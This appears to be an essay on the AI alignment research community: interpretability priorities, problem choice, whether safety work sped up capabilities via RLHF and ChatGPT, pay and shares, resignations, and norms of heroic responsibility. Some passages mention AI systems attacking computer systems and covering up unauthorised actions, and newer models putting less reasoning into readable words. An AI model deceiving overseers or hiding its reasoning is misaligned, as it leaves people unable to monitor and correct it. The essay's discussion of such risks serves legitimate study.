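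Gao's case for ambitious interpretability rests partly on curiosity, but this research also has tests of its own. Researchers identify the small circuit that they think produces a behaviour, disable everything else, and check whether the behaviour remains. In 2022, one such circuit for a simple behaviour included more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But they do this in networks they trained from scratch to be easy to interpret, so they still have to show that the method works on existing models.

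According to Gao, publishing incentives also hold ambitious work back. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests. A researcher who adopts a slightly stricter test may therefore spend months on a result that is much sounder than an old one but looks no more impressive, and nobody wants to write that paper. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) describes a bias in practical work, where researchers who compare interpretability with simpler methods keep whatever scores well, whether or not it helped anyone understand the network.

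Anthropic has since moved in DeepMind's direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that the team, which had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, now focuses more on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the latest models put less of their reasoning into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so people who read only the text may miss more. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time. These uses had barely come up in 2023, so even if Segerie was right then, his view may not hold now.

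Taste probably did more to bring people into interpretability than to keep them working on its original goal. Researchers at two leading companies moved away from a goal they had found beautiful, and gave reasons others could check. But DeepMind's announcement came more than two years after Segerie's critique. Companies also benefit from quick, usable results, which could explain the change just as well as good judgement does, though the DeepMind team says it has a lot of autonomy and wasn't trying to prove itself useful to Google.

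### Searching under the streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth accuses most of the field of choosing problems because they are easier to work on. He compares this to the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his story of two new researchers, Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. After a few months she realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems, produces some toy results and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders keep paying. His results are easy to see, but it is hard to measure whether they have made humanity safer.

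A third researcher, Carol, gets further into Alice's problem. She sees that tampering with the camera would stop people from learning from their mistakes, and she briefly wonders how to manage without trusting the camera at all. She can't see where to start, so she turns to something easier. Wentworth thinks that researchers turn away from the hard problem first and find a justification afterwards. Most often they don't think about whether the easier problem helps, because the people around them treat the work as useful.

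Wentworth blames recruitment through effective altruist student clubs, which bring in fairly typical science students. He thinks real progress takes roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, and would like people with those skills to form a largely separate community.

The story of Alice and Bob explains how easy topics could take over a field, but Wentworth acknowledges that it would work just as well if Bob's topic were the right one. He assumes that most of the field is looking in the wrong place and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. One reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is people correctly choosing problems they can make progress on, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. The reviewer thought most of the essay read like someone who enjoys a physics-style approach complaining that the average researcher has different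 tastes.

Researchers can also leave a hard topic for reasons unrelated to taste. A reply to *The Field of AI Alignment* pointed out that MIRI had created agent foundations, so when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that the approach was doomed.

### Problems that leaders can't see

Wei Dai worries that work on easily understood problems could be worse than useless. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system until the problem is solved. An illegible problem is so obscure or easy to overlook that they may release the system anyway. Dai's examples of illegible problems, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, include people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the danger of relying on AI for safety research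 if it isn't competent at philosophy. Researchers and funders tend to miss the same problems that leaders miss, so few people work on them.

Solving a real problem could do harm. In an example with invented numbers, ten researchers face a legible problem that needs 40 person-years of work and an illegible one that needs 60. The company will release its system as soon as they solve the legible one.

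| Researchers on the legible problem | Researchers on the illegible problem | Release after | Progress on the illegible problem by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 5 years | 17% |
| 5 | 5 | 8 years | 67% |
| 4 | 6 | 10 years | 100% |

Putting more people on the legible problem leads to an earlier release, with the other problem still unsolved. If the leaders understood both problems, they would delay the release until both were solved. The ten researchers would then need ten years however they were first divided between the problems, as long as those who finished one moved to the other. Dai therefore thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

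Dai's argument depends on leaders being willing to wait. One reader doubted that they would, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If the company in the example will release its system after five years regardless, assigning eight people to the legible problem would at least solve it, whereas assigning only four would leave both problems half solved. The same reader feared that Dai's advice would draw scarce talent from urgent problems into unproductive reflection, since people may have neglected some problems for good reason.

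Dai came up with the distinction after hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had often said that the field needed more philosophers, but felt bad about the news without knowing why. The reason turned out to be that Dai wanted philosophers to work on illegible problems. A reader suggested that Carlsmith could make those problems legible to Anthropic's employees, and Dai agreed that this was a good point.

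### Reasons to work on what is tractable

Dai attributes to Christiano the reply that people may have to solve an easy problem before they can attempt a hard one. Researchers who learn to align today's models, as with RLHF (whatever its effect on capabilities), may gain the knowledge and skills to align much more powerful ones. Similarly, the DeepMind team says that interpretability findings about a current model will rarely matter for safety by themselves, but that a project can show which methods of investigation work. If people choose easy problems for this reason, they should move on to harder versions once they have the skills. Dai would also ask whether the problem they are preparing for is itself fairly legible.

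AI systems may soon take over much of the alignment work that is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Public benchmarks already measure such failures, so the agents could propose a training method, try it and see whether the scores improved. The best of the agents' methods beat those of twenty-eight experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

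The people who built those benchmarks worked on problems where progress was easy to measure, and they made it possible to automate some alignment research. That counts in favour of their work, but it is also a reason for people to spend less time on such problems now and more on problems without benchmarks, such as eliciting latent knowledge.

Another reply to Wentworth and Dai is that nobody yet knows which problems are central. evhub opens with a chart by Chris Olah that compares how hard alignment might be to the difficulty of other tasks, from building the steam engine to solving P versus NP. If alignment is like the steam engine, people can solve it by tinkering with working systems, but if it is like P versus NP, decades of theory may not be enough. Researchers who disagree about how hard alignment is will also disagree about which of their colleagues' work is useful.

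This uncertainty is a good reason to support several approaches at once. Christiano's Alignment Research Center, for example, is still pursuing a theoretical approach to failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to catch reliably. Suppose an AI system fails catastrophically once in every ten million uses. A company that tests it a million times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hope of estimating such a risk from the structure that a network acquires in training, without observing a failure. Researchers could then train the network to lower the estimate. The approach may never work, but it would be very useful if it did.

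One critic of Gao's essay thought full understanding was probably impossible, but still liked most of the research and wanted it in the field's overall portfolio. Variety works as insurance only if researchers spread out across different approaches, however, and hiring people for quick results pushes them toward the same ones. Anyone who defends variety as insurance should therefore want funders to pay extra for unpopular approaches, rather than accept whatever mixture happens to exist.

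### Research or campaigning?

Some critics think the whole field works on what is easiest for its researchers rather than what would help most. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, and others have argued that technically minded people prefer research to policy or campaigning because they enjoy it and are good at it. In these critics' view, such people then treat the danger from AI as a technical problem, when the best hope may be to persuade governments to slow AI companies down.

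The numbers partly support this. Most of the alignment researchers in the 2024 survey wanted to pause or dramatically slow AI development, yet they were spending their careers on research. However, the 2025 headcount found nearly as many people in policy, governance and advocacy as in technical work. Many of the policy staff write reports and advise officials, which suits people who like analysis, so the headcount is a poor measure of how many try to win over the public.

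A researcher who supports a pause can still have a good reason not to campaign for one. Someone with ten years of experience with neural networks may be a poor public speaker, and campaigners need evidence that only researchers can produce. Lindsey lists clear public explanations of why models misbehave among the things his team now provides. Dai's advice to make illegible problems legible also requires both research and persuasion. But skill is a weaker excuse for a student, who could still learn either research or campaigning.

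Some people do change course when they come to think that research isn't enough. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. Benton was moving to METR, which evaluates companies' systems from outside. The work there is still mostly technical, so Benton could act on a new view of the problem and keep using a researcher's skills. MIRI made a bigger change when it moved from mathematics to persuasion.

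### How could anyone tell taste from judgement?

A researcher who loves interpretability and one who chose it for good reasons may do the same work, but they will probably behave differently when circumstances change.

| Situation | If taste decides | If judgement decides |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence builds up against a topic | People stay and find new reasons for it | People start to leave |
| Some researchers expect dangerous AI in three years and others in thirty | Both groups choose similar topics | The first group chooses work that pays off sooner |
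| People have learned what an easy version of a problem can teach them | They carry on with it | They try a harder version |
| AI agents become better than people at a topic | People keep doing it by hand | People move to what the agents can't do |

By the first test, DeepMind's decision about sparse autoencoders looks like judgement rather than taste. The second test would need only a short survey, but researchers would have to give their forecasts before they chose a topic. Otherwise, some might decide that dangerous AI is a long way off because they love slow, fundamental work. It is too early to apply the last test because the agents that beat the 28 researchers are so new.

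None of these comparisons would show how much the pressure to publish matters, since that pressure can keep researchers away from a hard topic even when they like it and think it important. A funder could test this by offering a random half of its new researchers two years' pay with no requirement to produce a paper, and the other half its usual terms. If many more of the first group chose hard topics, the usual terms had been discouraging people from choosing them, and the funder could change those terms.

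## Can wanting to save the world distort a researcher's judgement?

Researchers who love a topic may invent reasons to stay with it. Richard Ngo thinks people who want to save the world also deceive themselves, with worse results. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a post on the history of the field, argues that alignment researchers drove much of the last decade's progress in capabilities. He thinks they could believe they were helping because they judged research by its likely effect on the world. Ngo saw some of this himself at DeepMind and then on OpenAI's governance team, which he has since left, according to the podcast Manifold.

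The field's plan was to speed up alignment more than capabilities. To judge whether a project does this, a researcher has to compare the world with the project to the world without it, which nobody can observe. The world without it could have gone in so many ways that a clever person can nearly always imagine one that makes their project look helpful. Ngo says people do this when they want a job or someone's approval, or badly want to matter. This is motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they want and believe the evidence led them to it.

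A community can correct such mistakes if its members point them out. Ngo says people in this one rarely did, because they were afraid to criticise its powerful members and thought it polite to assume an honest mistake. When he recently reread one of the few early posts on the subject, by Adam Shimi, he found that he had strongly downvoted it himself, probably because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

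Ngo isn't sure that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because showing this would require the kind of reasoning he distrusts. He claims that people can't be trusted with great power if they tend to produce the opposite of what they intend, a tendency he calls "pessimization". He also thinks alignment researchers consider their impact more earnestly than any other community of similar size. If he is right, considering one's impact earnestly does little to prevent pessimization.

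### Would somebody else have done it?

People at the AI companies often argued that if they didn't build something, someone else would. An example with invented numbers shows why that argument is hard to judge. Suppose a team can release a chatbot that uses a new safety method but also attracts investment to AI. Each month of having the method does 1 unit of good, and each month of extra investment does 2 units of harm. The table gives the total for the first year, depending on what a rival would have done.

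| A rival would have released a similar chatbot | With the same safety method | With no safety method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months later | −3 | +6 |
| 12 months later | −12 | −12 |

If the rival would have used the same method, the team can take credit for it only until the rival catches up, just as it is to blame for the investment only until then. The project does harm either way, but it does good only if the rival was both close behind and careless. A reader of *What just happened?* described the usual reasoning as "a kind of accounting fraud", in which people count the good effects of their work as their own but assume that the bad ones would have happened anyway. This criticism is fair if the rival would have been equally careful but not if it would have been careless, and the team has no way of checking which is true.

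### From RLHF to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano thought people might build artificial general intelligence by scaling up existing methods, without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence, and he wanted alignment researchers to prepare for systems of that kind. His prediction has held up well. By about 2018, researchers had proposed three ways to oversee AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Geoffrey Irving proposed debate. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, which would combine many systems that imitate people into a more capable whole. Jan Leike proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge harder and harder work. All three needed systems that learn from human judgement, so the researchers started with RLHF.

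In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and a second network learns to predict which one they would prefer. Training then pushes the model towards outputs that the second network scores highly. Christiano and his colleagues first used this to teach simple behaviours in toy environments, then applied it to language models. In 2022 OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions.

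RLHF would have been of little use for this without a strong language model. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model good enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". He then led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company and Irving supported it.

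The last ingredient was WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers John Schulman, who was working on WebGPT, giving reasons to count it as alignment research. His argument was roughly that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. Another employee, then on the reinforcement learning team, recalls telling everyone involved that this was obviously not a good theory of how to help.

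OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A researcher who was on the team around then described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question answering and RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing. It grew faster than any earlier product and brought many billions of dollars into AI. People had given a safety reason for most of the steps that led to it, but Ngo points out that someone with unusual foresight who wanted only to advance capabilities would have done much the same things.

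### Christiano's defence

Christiano later defended the work on RLHF. He argued that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT, which would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an "overhang", a stock of easy improvements that people leave unused for a while and then use all at once. In his view, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt later.

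Invented dates make the overhang argument easier to judge. Suppose AI becomes alarming at one level of ability and unstoppable at a higher one.

| Investment takes off | AI becomes alarming | AI becomes unstoppable | Quiet years from 2022 | Alarming years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2022 | 2028 | 2030 | 6 | 2 |
| Several years later | 2031 | Mid-2031 | 9 | ½ |

Delay gives researchers a year and a half more in total, but they lose most of the period when politicians are paying attention and there are alarming systems to study. The early start is better if a year in that period is worth more than two quiet ones, which is quite possible.

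Ngo objects that people applied this argument to whatever they already wanted to speed up. Some applied it to investment, some to algorithms and some to public awareness of AI, and each assumed that something else would slow AI down later. But if safety-minded people speed up everything, nothing will be left to slow it down. If early investment in the example also paid for new chip factories, and so left one alarming year instead of two, that year would have to be worth more than six quiet ones to justify the early start. Sam Altman told Ngo in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would help relieve an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would have made the overhang bigger.

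Ngo also thinks the argument fails if AI can improve its own software so fast that hardware hardly matters, as many people in AI safety now believe. One reader replied that even this process would be slower if it began when the world had fewer chips. That seems right, so part of Christiano's argument still holds.

The evidence that RLHF mattered to ChatGPT is weaker than Ngo first suggested. OpenAI had reported that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Ngo takes the larger model to have been trained on good examples, which would make this a direct test of Christiano's claim. But OpenAI described it only as GPT-3, and if it had no such training, the comparison is weak evidence about the claim. Beth Barnes added that the small model had been trained on the preferences of the same people who judged it. Ngo conceded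 that this could greatly reduce the factor of 100, but he still finds it suspicious that Christiano didn't discuss the result at all.

That complaint about the defence is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the original decision was dishonest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rarely praises this kind of work, liked a follow-up paper that used RLHF to summarise text, because the researchers had measured how the method breaks down when a model is optimised too hard for a high score. Ngo said learning this moved him a little towards thinking RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time.

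### The rivals had the same worries

ChatGPT's closest competitors also came from people who said they were working on safety. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and warned his colleagues there that they were behind. DeepMind's senior scientists doubted that language alone could lead to general intelligence. In 2020 Irving helped to start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected this to be too easy to work. Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose language assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly", but Ngo points out that Anthropic had to build the assistant before it had anything to align.

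So the careless rival in the table was often another alignment researcher with the same method and the same excuse. Ngo calls this a colossal failure of coordination. He also questions the sincerity of people who had justified building language models by arguing that they were safer than systems trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers at all three companies then applied reinforcement learning to the language models, which Ngo takes as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. But those researchers may have thought that adding a little reinforcement learning to a language model was much safer than training a system that way from the start, which is not obviously foolish.

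Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out, and Amodei says the company kept it private to avoid speeding up the race. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for this. At least one of his readers wishes it had released the chatbot first, because it might then have the public influence that OpenAI has now, though there is no way to test this.

### Was it duty that misled them?

This evidence shows that people gave safety reasons for capabilities work, but not that a sense of duty led them to it. Ngo thinks many of them wanted to do something that felt important, perhaps because they needed to have an impact, feared wasting their potential, or were drawn to the money, prestige and power that tend to come with influential work. Prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI himself.

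Some readers thought the motives were simpler. One remembers Amodei getting excited about machine learning, staying up late to code, and saying something like "wow, I think I could actually be really good at this!" Another thinks that most people in AI safety are more excited by AI than repelled by it. The community grew partly out of transhumanism, whose supporters hope that technology will cure death, and many of its members still react to a new ability with delight first and worry later. If these readers are right, curiosity did at least as much as duty to advance capabilities.

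Duty could still have made things worse. Someone who simply wants to build a chatbot doesn't need an excuse, but won't get much help from people who think chatbots are dangerous. WebGPT got their help because somebody had described it as alignment research.

### What Ngo would do instead

Ngo no longer wants to rally people around "alignment research". He still considers alignment a real and extremely important problem, but the term now covers so much that the label is a poor guide to whether a piece of work will help. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he asked how anyone can think one kind of research is extremely good and another extremely bad if the two are so similar. In 2024 he had hoped to separate them by their content. Now he wants to support research that aims at deep scientific understanding and is done by people of high integrity.

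Ngo would like people to study debate between AI systems the way Darwin studied beetles, because there is a lot to notice about how such systems argue. An engineer working on debate, by contrast, wants to know whether it works. Ngo praises Owain Evans, who investigates odd behaviour in language models, and the early work on grokking and on circuits inside networks. He is most hopeful about agent foundations, although Slepnev, who helped create the field, has doubts about it.

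Ngo distinguishes integrity from altruism. He thinks the community trusted people too readily because they gave to charity or were vegan, and cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist whose cryptocurrency exchange turned out to be a fraud. He sees better evidence of integrity in someone who criticises the powerful when few people around them do. He also wants researchers to state publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and to admit when those beliefs turn out to be false. For example, if Amodei had said publicly that Anthropic would not advance capabilities, its employees could have held him to it.

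His other main rule is to decide as if you were choosing for many more people than yourself. He compares arguments about marginal effects to the reasoning of an investor who thinks the market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. One investor may succeed, but everyone who reasons this way makes the bubble bigger. Somebody who followed the rule would be less likely to take a job at a company they thought unethical in the hope of limiting the damage it does.

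The rule doesn't always give the answer Ngo expects. One reader concluded that if everyone who fears AI followed the advice to leave the companies, only people without that fear would be left to build it. To apply the rule, you have to decide which people you are choosing for and what the others will do, which are again questions about consequences.

Ngo also admires people who give up credit to avoid speeding up AI. The independent researcher Janus knew for more than a year that language models do better when asked to reason step by step, and as Ngo understands it, she deliberately kept fairly quiet about this. But someone who pressed EleutherAI, an open research group, to do the same now doubts that it made a difference and might not do it again.

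### Is a principle harder to bend?

A reader of Ngo's first post doubted that principles would protect anyone from self-deception, because people can pick whichever principles or interpretations suit them. People who agree that integrity matters may still disagree about whether honesty only forbids lying or also requires them to volunteer every important fact. Another reader replied that a principle becomes hard to change once a community has adopted it. Estimates of consequences change all the time, often for good reasons, so a self-serving change is easy to hide.

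That reply is persuasive, but it describes a community that has already agreed on its rules. Ngo's recent experience suggests how hard the rules are to follow. Irving's organisation, Resolution, offered him a job and then withdrew the offer. Ngo writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that during the interviews he shared a document he had written about the dangers of automating alignment research. His concern was that a system that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too. But he didn't press the organisation on how it planned to avoid this problem.

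### Did the field have a better option?

Alignment researchers may have advanced capabilities more than alignment because capabilities were much easier to advance. One of Ngo's readers started from this assumption and added that anyone who draws attention to how powerful AI could be will inspire some people to build it. If that is the explanation, an honest field might have ended up with a similar record, and it isn't clear what Ngo thinks it should have done. But staying out of the companies was possible, and it required no progress on alignment.

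*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) argues that the field was too weak to do much better. It counts several struggles over the direction of OpenAI, including the attempt to fire Altman and the break-up of the superalignment team, and finds that safety advocates won only two. A pact between the leading companies would also have needed some way to restrain Meta and xAI, whose models had nearly caught up by 2025. If safety advocates need half of a company's staff to win a fight over its direction and have 5%, they should spend their time recruiting, because open confrontation will only show how few they are.

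Wei Dai thinks the trouble started earlier. For years MIRI planned to build a self-improving, friendly AI with a small team that might have included a single philosopher. MIRI had little money or prestige to corrupt it at the time, and its staff didn't try to justify each piece of research by its effects. If they still planned so badly, the cause may be that people are bad at strategy in general. Ngo answered that MIRI's plan was at least safe to fail at, because it began with theory, and a group that never gets past theory builds nothing dangerous. That is an advantage over the companies' plans, but Dai is still right that people can be badly wrong about strategy even when money and status aren't influencing them.

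### Marks on what counts as science

Sam Marks, whom Buck Shlegeris had praised for making interpretability useful, now leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic. In an exchange under *What just happened?*, he said that Ngo had a warped idea of good science. Marks argued that alignment researchers keep running into questions about capabilities and do worse work if they avoid them. He also said they should try the simple method first. If debate seems to work, for example, they can't tell whether the arguing helped unless they know how well plain RLHF does on the same task. He thinks practical tests are the best way to find out which insights are real, and that people who trust their own sense of deep progress are likely to fall for an intellectual fad.

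Ngo pointed out that experts have often taken decades to recognise a breakthrough. They have also taken decades to recognise mistakes, so a long wait for recognition doesn't show whether an idea is right or wrong.

Marks agreed with more of the argument than one might expect. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, so if those choices made things worse, he should change what he does rather than plead that this time is different. But he wasn't convinced that they had made things worse. Today's models could do far more damage than they do, they write out much of their reasoning in words people can read, and they can help with work that has no checkable answer. Marks credits much of this to the decision to build on language models, while Ngo thinks most of it was luck. The readable reasoning may not last, since Lindsey's team at Anthropic has found that the newest models put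 less of their reasoning into words.

Marks and Ngo came closest to agreeing when they compared the situation to the years before the First World War. Marks suggested that he might be like an engineer who makes weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes the army more effective. Ngo loved the analogy and extended it. In his version, a peace movement warns so vividly about modern weapons that governments set up laboratories to develop them, and the movement's leaders then take jobs there making the weapons more accurate. Each leader can truthfully say that accurate weapons kill fewer bystanders, but the movement can no longer tell which of its members are sincere.

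Marks concluded that people who want to improve the world should not work on accelerating their favourite AI company. He would rather they join an outside group such as METR or Redwood Research, a government institute, or a company's safety team. He also thinks that working at a company to gain influence over it is currently a weak plan, partly because employees will matter less as AI takes over their work. Because his salary depends on Anthropic, this advice is more believable than a defence of the company would have been.

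### Can people keep turning down money and status?

Jan Kulveit runs the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, which has tried to follow something like Ngo's advice. At a retreat in early 2023, its members discussed giving language models a place to write down intermediate thoughts, and software that would let them act as agents. Both ideas would obviously have advanced capabilities, so the group published nothing and went back to theory. Kulveit thinks the group might have become bigger, richer and more famous if it had pursued them. Instead, it had trouble keeping staff and raising money until 2026. He wrote under *What just happened?* that people get almost no credit for "steps not taken".

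Kulveit made the same point about Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo holds up as a model of integrity. People listen to Kokotajlo partly because he used to work at OpenAI. If he had been even more principled, he would never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of him.

John Wentworth agreed with the facts but thought Kulveit's comment was missing a mood. Wentworth could very likely earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, but he doesn't want to, because he would much rather not die. He argued that, to somebody who keeps the danger in mind, hastening human extinction for a few million dollars is an idiotic bargain, and trouble with funding is far better.

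Kulveit doubts that most people can keep this up. Their beliefs drift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even useful, so they seldom consciously decide to help kill everyone for money. Clever people drift just as far, with better arguments. Others resist by letting the fear of doom overrule everything else they want, much as some people avoid sex for fear of hell. Kulveit considers that unhealthy and a poor state of mind for conceptual research. He knows perhaps tens of people who can manage it sensibly, and would rather change the incentives than rely on sacrifice.

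Wentworth accepted this as a description of most people. He has trained himself to think "IT'S A TRAP!" whenever he feels drawn to conventional status, because he believes that people who pursue it end up with less power. He suspects that most people have to learn this through painful experience.

Self-interest alone doesn't justify Wentworth's choice, even though his reason sounds selfish. Like the programmer in the earlier example, he can lower his own risk of death only very slightly, which is too small a benefit to give up millions for. His choice makes sense if he also cares about the other eight billion people, or if he thinks of himself as deciding for everyone in his position, as Ngo recommends.

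Ngo said he was writing mainly for the few people who are close to being able to do what Wentworth does. Reaching them may be enough to start a new research tradition, but it won't reform the companies building the systems, which have thousands of employees.

### Pay and shares

Wentworth's factor of ten is the difference between his income and a capabilities researcher's. Safety researchers at the same companies also earn far more than most people outside those companies, and the gap is widest for campaigners. One person who replied to Ngo had left a job to help lead PauseAI Germany, had hardly any money, and trusted that he would survive somehow.

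AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which can bias people more than a salary does because the value of the shares depends on the company's success. A safety researcher who owned 0.001% of a company worth $1 trillion would have a stake of $10 million. If they argued successfully for a delay that cut the share price by 10%, they would lose $1 million. Even if nobody threatened them, that prospect could make them find the case for delay a little less convincing than they otherwise would.

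A stock-market listing, such as Anthropic's in November 2026, can also make staff less dependent on their employer. Staff at a private company often can't sell their shares, so their wealth stays tied to the company. After a listing, they can usually sell once a waiting period ends, and then do as they like. Ngo says the money and prestige he got from OpenAI help explain why he is in a position to recommend integrity, and that this should make people more sceptical of him and his advice.

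Much of the new money may go back into the field. Amodei has written that all of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. One of Ngo's readers imagined $5 billion of philanthropy from Anthropic in a single year, and predicted that it would go to people who already have status or who wine and dine the donors. That sum would be about 400 times what Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Even if the donors never ask for anything, an organisation that hopes for such a grant has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic. The bias could then spread to researchers who own no shares and have never worked for an AI company.

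### What a resignation can show

How strongly a public resignation shows that somebody meant what they said depends on what they gave up and where they went next. People often treat the resignation alone as proof.

Kokotajlo was prepared to give up the most. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after a public outcry and he kept the shares, but he couldn't have known that would happen when he refused. His refusal is strong evidence that he cared about being able to speak.

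Leike's departure in the same year is harder to interpret. It took some courage to complain in public about OpenAI's priorities, but within weeks he was working on similar problems at Anthropic. His move shows that he was unhappy with OpenAI, but not that he would have accepted less money or prestige, because he apparently didn't have to. Benton's move in 2026 from the safety team at Anthropic, a leading company, to METR, a nonprofit, is somewhat better evidence that a researcher will make sacrifices for a principle.

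Christiano and his colleague Jacob Hilton both left OpenAI for a small theoretical research group. One reader thought this was evidence that prestige hadn't been steering them. Ngo answered that a company offers less and less to someone who has already spent a few years there. By the same standard, he doesn't think he deserves much credit for leaving OpenAI himself, mainly because he left after it had dissolved the team he worked with. He would claim more credit for leaving DeepMind in 2020, when he had less to fall back on, to do conceptual research at Cambridge.

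Some people leave AI safety because they have stopped worrying. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer, for *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that he quit a job in the field because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He expects current methods to be enough. If he is sincere, he left because he thought others no longer needed his help, which is the reason one would hope for in a person moved by duty.

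Ngo also wrote in August 2026 that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to push the frontier of capabilities, and took this as a sign that the staff had gradually got used to the change. But staying is much weaker evidence than resigning. Suppose that 50 of a company's 100 safety researchers would put principle ahead of pay and 50 would not, and that 20% of the first group and 5% of the second resign in public when the company changes course. Someone who resigns then has an 80% chance of being principled, up from 50%. Someone who stays has a 46% chance, so an outsider learns almost nothing about them.

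## What does the community tell its members about duty, guilt and enjoyment?

Alignment researchers have written a lot of advice to one another about how to feel about their work. In some of it, they hold each person responsible for whether humanity survives, and in some they warn against guilt and fear. A newcomer may well read both kinds in the same week, sometimes from the same writer.

### Answering for the outcome

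The best-known norm is "heroic responsibility", from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Hermione thinks she has acted responsibly once she tells a teacher that bullies are hurting other girls. Harry disagrees and tells her that if the teacher fails to stop the bullying, it is still Hermione's fault, because "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". LessWrong's reference entry, *Heroic responsibility*, quotes this passage.

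A later post, also called *Heroic responsibility*, started a long argument about what this requires. One reader gave the example of E. D. Morel, who worked for a shipping company in 1891 and noticed that its ships took guns and manacles to the Congo and came back with rubber. It wasn't Morel's job to wonder why, but he found out that people were using the guns to steal the rubber, and he dedicated himself to stopping them.

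Another reader pointed out that there are countless problems no one will ever solve, so the norm seems to make all of them your job. Defenders replied that nobody can assign you heroic responsibility. You choose to take it for a particular problem, and then you answer for every part of that problem, including the decision to give up. This makes the norm milder than Singer's, since you may decline. But someone who expects AI to kill everyone may not feel they have a choice, because everyone would still die whichever other problem they picked.

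One person found the idea of heroic responsibility "immensely toxic". A friend was threatening suicide and blaming them for not helping enough, and they escaped only by deciding that they weren't responsible for the friend's life. Someone objected that a responsibility other people push on to you isn't heroic. The first person replied that Harry allows no such exception, which seems to be the right reading of "no matter what".

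*Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* adds that a James Bond villain also refuses to leave the job to others. The norm concerns how hard people should try and leaves their goals open. Anyone who founded an AI company because they didn't trust their rivals to build AI safely was arguably living up to it.

The norm also suits some people better than others. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a nurse, wrote an essay defending sidekicks, pointing out that Frodo needed Samwise. She could happily have stayed a nurse in Ottawa for forty years, and had thought about leaving the rationalist community because people kept saying she owed it to the world to be more ambitious. The essay drew more than 200 comments, including an endorsement and an apology from Yudkowsky.

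### Advice against guilt and fear

In *Replacing guilt*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2015) described two kinds of people who are motivated by guilt. Some watch television all day and feel so bad about it that they work furiously the next day. Others feel guilty whenever they stop working before they collapse from exhaustion. Soares thought guilt was an "unhealthy and inefficient" motivator but found it common among effective altruists, and he wrote a long series of posts to help them replace it with intrinsic motivation.

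In the series, Soares removes the self-punishment but keeps the responsibility for the outcome. The series' page on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Replacing Guilt*, warns that nature will measure us "only by what actually happens", which is close to Harry's standard. In later posts Soares recommends desperation, recklessness and defiance, calling them "dubious virtues" because each easily becomes a vice. A surgeon can take full responsibility for a patient's death and still sleep that night, but few people find it easy to separate responsibility from self-punishment.

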